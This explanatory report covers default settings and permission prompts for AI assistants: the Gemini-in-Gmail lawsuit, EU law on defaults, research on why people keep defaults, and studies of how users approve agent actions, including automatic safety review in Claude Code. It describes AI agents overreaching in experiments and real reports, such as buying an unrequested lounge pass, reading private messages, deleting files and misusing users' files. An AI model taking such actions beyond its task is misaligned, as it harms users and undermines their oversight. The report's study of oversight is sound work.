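In November 2025, people conflated two separate accusations about these settings. One was that Google was using users' email to train Gemini. On 20 November, the YouTuber Dave Jones warned in a post that Gmail had automatically opted users in. PPC Land put the post's audience at 7.9 million. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments* spread a similar claim the same day.

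On 21 November, a Google spokesperson said that the company had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. Malwarebytes then corrected its article and withdrew its claim about training, Vice reported.

The other accusation comes from *Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit in federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that Google used to require users to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then turned it on for everyone who had not disabled the setting. Thomas Thele, the first named plaintiff, says he did not turn the setting on and was not notified of a change, according to the National Law Review. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose communications Gemini had tracked in this way.

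Google's denial does not fully answer this claim. Brinkmann noted that smart features had not included AI until recently and that Google added Gemini to them in 2025. If that is right, Google could have changed what the setting controls without changing any user's setting. Someone who had accepted flight summaries and suggested replies years earlier would then have Gemini as well, and "We have not changed anyone's settings" would still be true. The plaintiffs dispute that account, alleging that the default itself changed.

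In January 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Google accessed their data or that they suffered any harm, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*. Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to refile, as Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs had listed kinds of information Gemini could find in an inbox, such as medical and financial details, but had not identified anything it had read in theirs.

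The judge ruled on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs in a US federal court show a concrete injury of their own, and did not decide whether Google had changed the default or whether users had consented. Such an injury is hard to show here because a user normally can't see what an assistant has read in the background. According to Wen, a law firm associate, the plaintiffs also could not get an order against future use, partly because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. On that reasoning, providing an off switch helps a company defend turning the feature on by default.

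The plaintiffs have since filed an amended complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they accuse Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. The wording on Google's help page does fit a setting that is off by default. Google tells users there that they "agree" to its use of their content when they turn smart features on. No ruling on the amended complaint had been reported by early December.

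### What European law asks of a default

In the European Union, a regulator can act against a default setting without showing what happened to any particular person's data. Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose by default. The rule covers how much data a company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

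In November 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for breaching Article 25 of the GDPR, including its rule on defaults, after outsiders harvested Facebook users' details through tools meant for finding contacts.

Under Article 25(2), whether a connector must be off by default depends on the purpose of the data processing. If Alice asks an assistant to summarise an email, it has to read that email. It is harder to justify reading her whole inbox beforehand to suggest questions she might ask. A supplier could try to justify this by defining the purpose broadly, for example as "personalised assistance", and much of the legal argument would then be about whether that purpose is specific enough.

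The rules on consent probably explain Gmail's European default better. Google relies on consent as its legal basis for smart features in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2019 Planet49 case that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. A setting that is on by default is hard to distinguish from a pre-ticked box. These rules don't explain why the features are also off by default in Japan, and Google gives no reason for that.

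A European user who turns on Google's smart features, for example to get flight times in a calendar, consents only to the features. Google may also use the data it processes to provide them to improve them, relying on its legitimate interests rather than consent as the legal basis.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law rather than a privacy law, requires manufacturers to sell hardware and software with a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset a product to its original state. Manufacturers must also limit the ways an attacker can reach the product. These requirements, like most of the Act's obligations, apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market before that date have to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies the products afterwards. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

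The Act covers online services only in part. It treats an assistant's phone or desktop app as a product, along with the supplier's own servers to the extent that the app needs them to perform its functions. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a web browser, or a service such as Dropbox when the assistant's supplier neither designed it nor had it designed. If Alice uses ChatGPT both on her phone and in a browser, the Act may therefore apply to the default on her phone but not the one in her browser. OpenAI would probably find it simpler to use the same default in both.

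The Act doesn't specify a secure starting state for a connector or an approval prompt, so the manufacturer has to work it out from its own assessment of the product's risks. An assistant that reads mail without asking could comply if the manufacturer makes a good case that its other defences are strong enough, though a market regulator could disagree.

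## Do users and administrators change default settings?

Most people leave most settings unchanged, but the share who make a change depends heavily on the setting. In one count of Microsoft Word users, fewer than 5% had changed any setting. At one British company, 75% of new employees had abandoned an expensive pension default within a year. People change a default more often when they notice a drawback to it, already know what they would prefer, or are prompted to choose.

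No published study measures how often users or administrators change the connector defaults in an AI assistant. The nearest figure, from OpenAI, suggests that about three-quarters of its enterprise customers had turned connectors on by late 2025. The rest of the evidence concerns word processors, routers, phones, pensions and server software, and only some of it applies to connectors.

### What Word users left alone

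The best-known figure is that fewer than 5% of the Microsoft Word users in one experiment had changed any of the program's settings. It comes from Jared Spool's *Do users change their settings?*, an undated article about research from the early days of personal computers. Spool, who studies software usability, asked people to find the file in which Word kept its settings and email it in. Several hundred did, and a program checked the 150 or more settings in each file.

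That version of Word came with automatic saving turned off, so nearly all of these people risked losing work in a crash. The ones who gave interviews all assumed that Microsoft had a reason for this, and several said, "Microsoft must know what they are doing." In fact, a programmer had temporarily filled the settings file with zeros, which meant "off", and nobody replaced them with the proper defaults as the programmer had expected.

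The interviews are useful, but the 5% figure is weak evidence. Spool published no data and gave no date, Word version or exact number of files, so nobody can check the count. The participants were volunteers who could find a configuration file on a hard disk, so they were probably more technical than most Word users. The true share of people who changed settings may therefore have been even lower. The product is also decades old, and people who have since grown up with privacy menus may behave differently. Spool reports getting the same result in later versions of the experiment, but gives no numbers for those either.

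Programmers and designers were the exception, almost always changing at least one setting and often more than 40% of the options. But this finding must rest on very few people. If there were 400 files, fewer than 20 contained any change, and nearly all the programmers and designers must be among those. If the pattern is real, the people who design an assistant's settings are unusually likely to explore a settings page themselves and may wrongly expect their customers to do the same.

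### Routers and phones

*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people in Chinese and English. About 61% said they mostly accept the defaults when they set up equipment such as a router. The researchers estimated that 91% of participants' routers were running on default settings.

But over 90% of people who had set up their own router said they had changed the Wi-Fi password, and most had changed the administrator password too. Even among those who had used a technician or just plugged the router in, more than half had changed the Wi-Fi password. This is compatible with the 91% figure only because Ye and colleagues counted a router as running on defaults unless its owner had configured it and also claimed to read the settings and change them where appropriate. They therefore counted someone who chose a new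 password but clicked through everything else as keeping the defaults.

Which defaults people keep matters for security. A router's setup screens often ask for a new password, and most people know what a password is for. Most owners probably have no opinion about encryption protocols and may never see that setting again.

People with and without a technical background gave different reasons for accepting defaults. Among those without a technical background, 30% of the Chinese-language group and 44% of the English-language group said they did not understand the jargon. Those who worked in or had studied information technology more often said they wanted to use the equipment quickly and would change the settings later if necessary. About a third gave this answer, but the survey did not establish how many later changed the settings.

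These answers are self-reported, and nobody inspected the routers. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, who passed the survey on to their own acquaintances, so the sample does not represent any country's population. The most flattering answer, about reading every question and making appropriate changes, always came first in the list. The researchers suspect this is why so many people with no technical background chose it.

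For *Skip, Skip, Skip, Accept!!!*, Ramokapane, Mazeli and Rashid (2019) interviewed 27 iPhone and Android users in 2017. They gave each participant a phone reset to its original state and asked them to turn off features such as location services and ad tracking. Many managed to turn off location services, which came first, and assumed the rest would be as easy. Some then couldn't find the control for ad tracking, and one said they hadn't known there was an ad tracker. Three participants gave up while looking for settings.

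The researchers selected people who had set up a phone before and considered themselves reasonably good at it, so less confident users would presumably have done worse. But the participants were using unfamiliar phones, which made the tasks harder. The study had 27 participants, most of whom answered posters around a university, so it can't show how common any behaviour is, but it is better evidence of why people leave defaults alone.

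Twenty-four of the 27 wanted to use a phone first and deal with its settings later, 15 trusted the company behind it, and eight worried that changing a setting would break something. Participants tended to treat built-in features as part of the phone and were more cautious about apps they had downloaded. If users think about assistants in the same way, they will examine Gemini's access to Gmail less carefully than ChatGPT's, although both assistants may read the same inbox.

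Four participants cared about privacy but knew little about the features. After finishing the tasks, they quickly changed the settings on their own phones. They had kept the defaults until then because nobody had told them they could change the settings.

### When most people do change the default

Pension records are better evidence than surveys because they show what people did. Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs new staff up to a pension with a set contribution rate and investment, unless the employee chooses otherwise. The US Department of Labor's *Opting out of Retirement Plan Default Settings* summarises a study of over 100,000 new employees in 206 plans with automatic enrolment. Within a few years, 59% of participants had moved away from the default contribution rate, the default investments or both.

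The underlying working paper, by Burke, Hung and Luoto of the RAND Corporation, separates the two defaults. Far more people had changed the contribution rate than the investments. The same thing happened at a British company that Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*:

| Default | Changed in the US plans, within a few years | Changed at the British company, within 12 months |
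|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | 57% | 75% |
| Investments | 17% | 34% |

The same person can keep one default and change another. At the British company, 73% of the employees who had kept the default investments had changed their contribution rate. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people had some idea of how much they could afford to save but little idea of how to choose between funds. They also suggest that the default investments may already have suited most employees.

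The American employees also mostly adjusted their pension contributions rather than rejecting the pension. Over 95,000 of the roughly 100,000 people in the study participated in their plan, and about two-thirds of those who changed their contribution rate increased it. A comparable ChatGPT administrator would leave the Google Drive connector on but change what it was allowed to do. A study that recorded only whether the connector was on or off would miss that change.

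A default can have a large effect even when many people depart from it. Beshears and colleagues reviewed earlier field studies that compared automatic enrolment with plans that employees had to join themselves. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 26 to 91 percentage points over periods of up to a year, and by 12 to 36 points over two to five years. This difference in participation is the same quantity as 1 − *d* − *u* in the earlier arithmetic about connectors, and it shrinks as people gradually join or leave.

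A new workspace is likely to match the supplier's default settings more closely than one that has been running for three years. However, suppliers keep adding connectors, and each new one starts with the supplier's defaults.

### What makes people move

Money is one reason people change default settings. At one British company, the default retirement contribution was 12% of pay, much higher than the 1% to 6% in earlier studies, and the employer matched only contributions above 12%. Staying at exactly 12% was therefore probably a poor choice for most employees. After a year, only 25% were still contributing at the default rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. The study covered a single company and had no comparison group, so other features of the workforce may explain part of the difference.

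Employees who stayed at the default rate earned, on average, about a third less than Beshears and colleagues would have predicted from the choices of employees at other rates. The researchers concluded that low-paid employees faced higher barriers to making an active decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise. The people most affected by a default therefore may not change it, even when the stakes are high. Small firms with nobody to review connectors may also leave default settings in place.

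Nearly everyone can stay with the default even when the decision is important. Goda and Manchester, in *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, studied a firm that was moving from a traditional pension to individual retirement accounts. Existing employees could choose between the two, which could affect their income for decades, and the default depended on their age. They compared employees just above and just below the age cutoff and estimated that making a plan the default raised enrolment in it by 60 percentage points.

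These two cases probably differ because a 12% deduction appears on every payslip, while the consequences of choosing the wrong type of pension are distant and hard to calculate. A connector default resembles the second case. Leaving an unused connector on does no harm that an administrator can see until an attack or mistake involves it, but a missing connector annoys people the first time they ask the assistant to find a file.

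People are also more likely to act when they know what they want and the default is far from it. *Who is easier to nudge* (2016) cites earlier research in which employees who eventually chose a contribution rate close to the default took longer to leave it. This makes sense, because small improvements are easy to postpone. In the American plans, Burke and colleagues found that employees were more likely to raise their contributions when the default was too low to earn the employer's full matching payment, which gave them a specific reason to change and a rate to aim for. An administrator deciding about a connector usually has neither, unless the organisation already has a rule about which services may hold its data.

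The evidence that reminders lead people to change settings is more indirect. Some of the smartphone users told Ramokapane and colleagues that they changed built-in settings only when an app asked them to, and nine of the 27 assumed that if no prompt appeared, there was nothing to configure. The router owners who went through a setup process were the most likely to have changed their passwords. But neither study compared people who received a reminder with similar people who didn't, and people who choose to set up a router may already care more about passwords.

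Time to think may also affect whether people keep a default. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and four pilot studies in which the default had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or no effect when they had longer. But the participants were shown the choice, unlike an administrator who misses a supplier's notice.

### How large is the average effect?

The broadest estimate comes from Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. They combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, all of which compared an option that people had to choose with the same option selected in advance. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, selecting the option in advance raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all 58, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which statisticians write as *d* = 0.68. (This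 *d* has nothing to do with the share of administrators who turn a connector off.)

The effect varied widely across datasets. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no statistically significant effect in ten, and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. Neither is similar to an administrator's decision about whether software may read the company's email, so it would be a mistake to apply the 27-point average directly to connectors.

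Averages like this can also be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing. Filling in eight supposedly missing results raised the estimate to 0.80. They advised caution about their tests, partly because the studies' results varied so much.

Publication bias is disputed more fiercely in research on "nudges" in general, which include defaults as well as measures like smaller plates and nutrition labels. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results have gone unpublished, and their corrected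 average was 0.04, or practically zero.

Mertens and colleagues placed defaults in a category they called "structure". For this category, Maier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and judged the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

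The research blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions, and Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Their original article had already acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average effect was close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically, so that for every nudge that works well, another backfires. Only 9% of the published results were negative, so the correction works only if many more negative results went unpublished. If nudges seldom backfire and most do very little, the average would be higher, but the data alone can't show which explanation is right.

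The argument continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reported another set of effects that did not survive a correction for publication bias (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*).

This dispute matters less for app access than it might seem, because a default applies to everyone who takes no action, whereas a nutrition label works only if it changes somebody's mind. In the studies of automatic enrolment, which measured actual participation in pension plans, the smallest effect within a year was 26 percentage points. Some employers may have seen smaller effects that nobody published, but only a great many such cases would bring the average close to zero.

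### Three reasons for staying put

The simplest explanation for why people keep default settings is that changing them takes effort. A person has to find the setting, understand the options and choose between them, and may put this off indefinitely even after deciding it is worth doing. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* lists procrastination and inattention as possible causes, alongside the effort of opting out. An administrator may need only a few clicks to switch a connector off, but most of the work is finding out what the connector can read, who uses it and what will stop working.

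Jachimowicz and colleagues did not find that defaults had stronger effects where switching was harder. However, switching was similarly easy in most of the studies they combined, so this is weak evidence against the idea that people keep defaults because switching takes effort. Governments and companies can make switching much harder. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

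Defaults also influence people who are already looking at the choice, so effort can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment in the review by Beshears and colleagues, freelance psychologists in Italy went to a website to set their pension contributions. When the page preselected 20% instead of the minimum of 10%, the average contribution rose from 10.2% to 11.7%. The effect was small, evidently because most of them knew what they wanted to pay.

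People also keep defaults because they read them as advice, as the Word users did when they left automatic saving off. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how much each default in their collection would look like a recommendation, and those rated higher had larger effects. The raters inferred this from each study's design, so they may have misjudged what participants thought. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite research that found defaults have less influence when people distrust whoever set them.

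A supplier may well have reviewed a connector that is on by default, but it can't know which files a particular company has promised to keep confidential. An administrator could still easily assume that the supplier considers the connector safe for the organisation. OpenAI encourages this assumption by describing the apps in its new Enterprise starting set as "enterprise-ready". Sometimes the supplier doesn't intend a default as advice at all, as with Word's file of zeros.

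The third reason is that people don't know the setting exists. Better explanations and easier switches on a settings page can't help someone who never opens it. This problem is likely to be worst for features added after a user or administrator has set up an account. The smartphone study found that some people regarded configuration as a one-time task and assumed that their choices would stay in place.

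These reasons can reinforce one another. Administrators who trust the supplier have less reason to look for new settings, and being short of time gives them more reason to trust it. People may also dislike giving up what they already have. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects where people were likely to see the default as the status quo. Once staff have started using a connector, they are likely to complain if the administrator switches it off.

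### How administrators behave

Administrators are paid to manage settings, so they might behave like Spool's programmers. The best data come from Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015). They obtained the settings of all the many thousands of customers running one version of a commercial storage system, and checked the results against several hundred configuration files for the web server Apache and the database MySQL.

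Depending on the product, more than half of the administrators had set only 6% to 17% of the available options, and hardly anyone had changed up to 54% of them. But one product, a storage system, had 412 options, so even 6% would mean that most of its administrators had set about 25.

People in the study changed options with visible effects more often than options that concerned the software's internal workings. A connector's availability is a visible setting with an obvious meaning, so administrators probably change it more often than people changed the average option in the study. The rule for newly added actions and the meaning of an empty list of allowed domains are more like the options that people ignored.

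Leaving an option at its default is often sensible, and Xu and colleagues thought the products had too many options. But they also examined 620 user-reported problems and found that between 17.5% and 53.3% of the configuration errors arose because someone had kept a default that didn't suit their system. The options involved were not obscure ones that nobody uses. The cases came from support records and online forums, so they over-represent people who ran into trouble, and the study did not look at security settings in particular. The settings data for the storage system date from 2012 and 2013.

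Many administrators are less specialised than those who ran the storage systems. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) points out that cloud computing had brought in large numbers of semi-professional and non-professional administrators with limited expertise and little interest in managing systems. The owner of a twelve-person firm who buys ChatGPT Business is one such administrator, and may behave more like the router buyers than like a bank's security department.

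### How many organisations have turned connectors on?

The only supplier figure directly about connectors comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which draws on customers' usage data and a survey of 9,000 workers. About one in four enterprises had not enabled connectors to their company data, according to Resultsense's summary of the report (2025). SaaStr gives the same figure and says these organisations pay for ChatGPT Enterprise.

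If all of these customers started with connectors off, the Enterprise default at the time, about three-quarters of them changed the setting. That is far more than the Word figure would suggest, and it fits the idea that people change a default when it stops them from doing something they want.

The share of administrators who would turn on a particular connector could be much lower than three-quarters. A company that had enabled only Google Drive would presumably count as having enabled connectors, and the share for a little-known project tracker could be 2%. OpenAI's customers had also chosen to pay for an AI assistant, and many will have had staff or an OpenAI sales team urging them to use more of it.

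The figure also doesn't distinguish companies that had considered and rejected connectors from those that had never considered them. SaaStr treats the remaining quarter of companies as a failure and compares them to people "running a Ferrari on an empty tank", but some may have been hospitals or law firms with good reasons to keep an assistant away from their files.

Widely available features can go unused. In the same report, OpenAI says that 19% of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month had never tried its data analysis tool, compared with 3% of daily users. If connectors follow the same pattern, once an administrator makes a connector available, the heaviest users will be the first to link their accounts, and occasional users may never do so.

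No comparable figure exists for connectors that are on by default. OpenAI has not reported how many ChatGPT Business customers turn them off, and Microsoft has not reported how many administrators object during its seven-day review window. The share who change the default is probably lower than three-quarters, because employees complain when a popular connector is off, which reminds administrators to turn it on, but they simply don't use a connector they don't want.

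OpenAI could replace much of this guesswork with data it presumably already has. It could compare Enterprise workspaces opened shortly before the default changed in summer 2026 with those opened shortly after, and count how many administrators in each group had changed each setting a year later. Goda and Manchester similarly compared employees on either side of an age limit.

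## How do people decide when an assistant asks for permission?

People approve most of what an assistant asks for, including things the task doesn't need. In one test, only about one in seven paid software testers rejected a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary approval prompts. Participants in a shorter experiment that described each action in everyday language did better but still approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Writing rules in advance didn't help, because most of the rules required the assistant to ask again later.

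A supplier that makes "ask first" the default therefore hands the decision to someone who will probably say yes.

### Requests for data the task doesn't need

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people respond when an assistant asks for more data than a task needs. They recruited 205 people in the United States, excluded two for invalid responses, and had the rest imagine training a personal assistant for tasks such as booking travel and managing money. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, five of which included unnecessary data. They could agree or refuse, either permanently or just for that request.

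The researchers also asked participants to identify the data they thought a task required. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary.

Confusion can't explain the 38%. Some of this sharing was probably harmless, since participants were most willing to share data such as workspace names, which they gave out in 89% of the cases where the task didn't require them. They also made the opposite mistake with sensitive data, withholding Social Security numbers 46% of the time and passport details 54% of the time, often when the task required them.

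Preferences varied widely by subject. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones. In work tasks, they chose it for 44% of requests involving a calendar, 28% of those involving email and 23% of those involving cloud storage. About 85% of participants gave the same yes or no to every entertainment request, but fewer than half did so for shopping, finance or travel. A single permission setting per app may therefore suit a music service much better than an email account, which can hold both lunch invitations and tax returns.

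The experiment could have made people more or less careful than they are in real life. Participants answered questions about privacy beforehand and saw a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data, which should have made them more cautious. But no real data was at stake, so a careless answer had no consequences for them. The researchers also decided what each task needed, and a participant could reasonably have disagreed.

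### Could software predict the answer?

Wu and colleagues then built a model to answer permission requests on a person's behalf, using the person's earlier decisions, some background information and the choices of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. On the 26% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but the person would still have to answer the other 74%.

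These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the model only on permanent answers, "always share" and "never share", and left out the many cases in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again. Participants had agreed to share in 69% of the remaining 7,563 decisions, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right that often. Without any of a person's past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, it was right 77.7% of the time.

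The model also approved 15% of the requests that participants had refused. Even a model that copied a person's choices perfectly would repeat their bad decisions.

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, found similar limits when they tested nine leading AI models on the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. They gave the models each person's age, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, among other details, but none of their earlier data-sharing decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five options, so this is better than guessing and can't be compared directly with the 66.9%, but it is far too low for an assistant to rely on. People's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to their answers. An assistant that sets new users' permissions based on how much they say they care about privacy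 would often get them wrong.

### Writing the rules first

If people decide badly when an assistant asks for permission, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when nothing is interrupting them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

All participants supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

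One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, let eight run and sent ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
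|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action (margin of error 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rule writers and the model-review group was smaller and could be due to chance after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

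The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Participants in Wu and colleagues' study also put off the decision in more than half of their answers.

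It is less clear why the rule writers approved so many of the overreach prompts they saw. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious of them had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule writers blocked less overreach even when their automatic blocks are included. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

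The model-review group also shows the limits of filtering. The model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. Because the model never made the final decision on an overreach action, the experiment can't show whether people would be safer leaving that decision to it.

Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving of about 13 seconds compared with approving everything could easily be due to chance. Over months of use, rules would probably save more time, since people write them once.

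Yan acknowledges several limits. The study covered one scripted day without using participants' real money or messages. The four categories were broad, so a rule about spending had to cover both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass nobody had requested. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to rule writing alone. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had finished. Without them, the gap was similar, at 25 points, but the group had only 16 people.

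Approving overreach is also not always a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approvals that contradict the answers participants gave before the day began are a better sign of poor decisions. The rule writers faced 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

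### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed figures from real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. The company did not say whether it counted the same way both times, so the rise may not be real.

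Users who approve 97% of permission requests may still be reading them. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will approve 97. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, so they are willing to say no. Reviewing a plan lets users say how the work should be done, while a prompt to run one more command mostly delays the result.

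Many Claude Code users have stopped answering some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Yan's participants seldom chose "allow", but they wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas Claude Code users write theirs after being interrupted many times.

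People also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for beginners.

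Anthropic interprets this as users learning, with experience, to let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the people who stayed for 750 sessions may also be those who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Stepping in later works for actions a user can undo, such as an edit to a file with saved versions, but it doesn't help once the assistant has sent an email to the wrong person.

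### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which part of their behaviour was being measured. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits the common explanation that people tire of prompts and begin to click through them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people and doesn't directly show anyone becoming less careful. Fatigue also can't account for most of the failures, since about 83% of testers who saw the command early missed it too.

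The test has other weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own files were at risk, and they may have cared mainly about finishing the job. Anthropic also published the results to support its earlier decision to replace most prompts in Claude Code with automatic review. In this "auto mode", a separate model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

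Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm in both groups. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have done so because their work was riskier.

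Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to recognise a dangerous action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming assistants misusing files. They describe how a prompt can show an ordinary command to build software without revealing that a malicious component inside the software will read the user's passwords. They concluded that frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. Skipping a prompt is fairly sensible if reading it carefully doesn't help someone tell a safe action from a dangerous one.

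### Is office work like programming?

According to The Decoder, programming accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The usage data therefore reflect early adopters and may not predict what an accounts department or a family will do.

In some ways, office prompts should be easier to judge than coding prompts. Understanding "Send this message to Priya?" takes no technical knowledge, whereas a shell command may run to several lines of code. Someone who uses an assistant for email will probably see a few prompts a day, not the dozens or hundreds that Anthropic says some developers face. The participants in Yan's approve-everything group, who saw 18 plainly worded prompts, refused 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable,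 because one experiment used unrequested favours and the other used dangerous commands.

In other ways, office use is harder. Developers can usually restore earlier versions of their work, and they are more likely than most people to recognise a destructive command. An office worker may have no way to recall a message or to know that a shared folder contains salaries.

Anthropic is nevertheless extending auto mode beyond programming. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In August, Claude asked by default before sending each Gmail message, but it may no longer do so if the rollout went ahead. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code.

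### When a prompt is worth having

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking for permission more often can make an assistant less safe. A person can read all of five requests, but after approving 300 harmless actions will probably approve the dangerous one that follows.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an assistant takes 200 actions, one of which is harmful and comes late in the session. If the user has to approve all 200, the chance of catching it is about 5%. If software instead picks out the 20 riskiest actions and asks only about those, the user is fresher and catches the harmful action 17% of the time when it is among the 20. If the software picks it out in 70% of cases, the overall chance is about 12%, more than double. Asking less often is safer in this example as long as the software picks out the harmful action more than about 29%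 of the time. The calculation assumes that the number of prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%, which the test didn't establish.

A person who clicks through permission prompts adds almost nothing to a good automatic check, which is an argument for letting software block some actions itself. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and human testers caught only six of those. Using both together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

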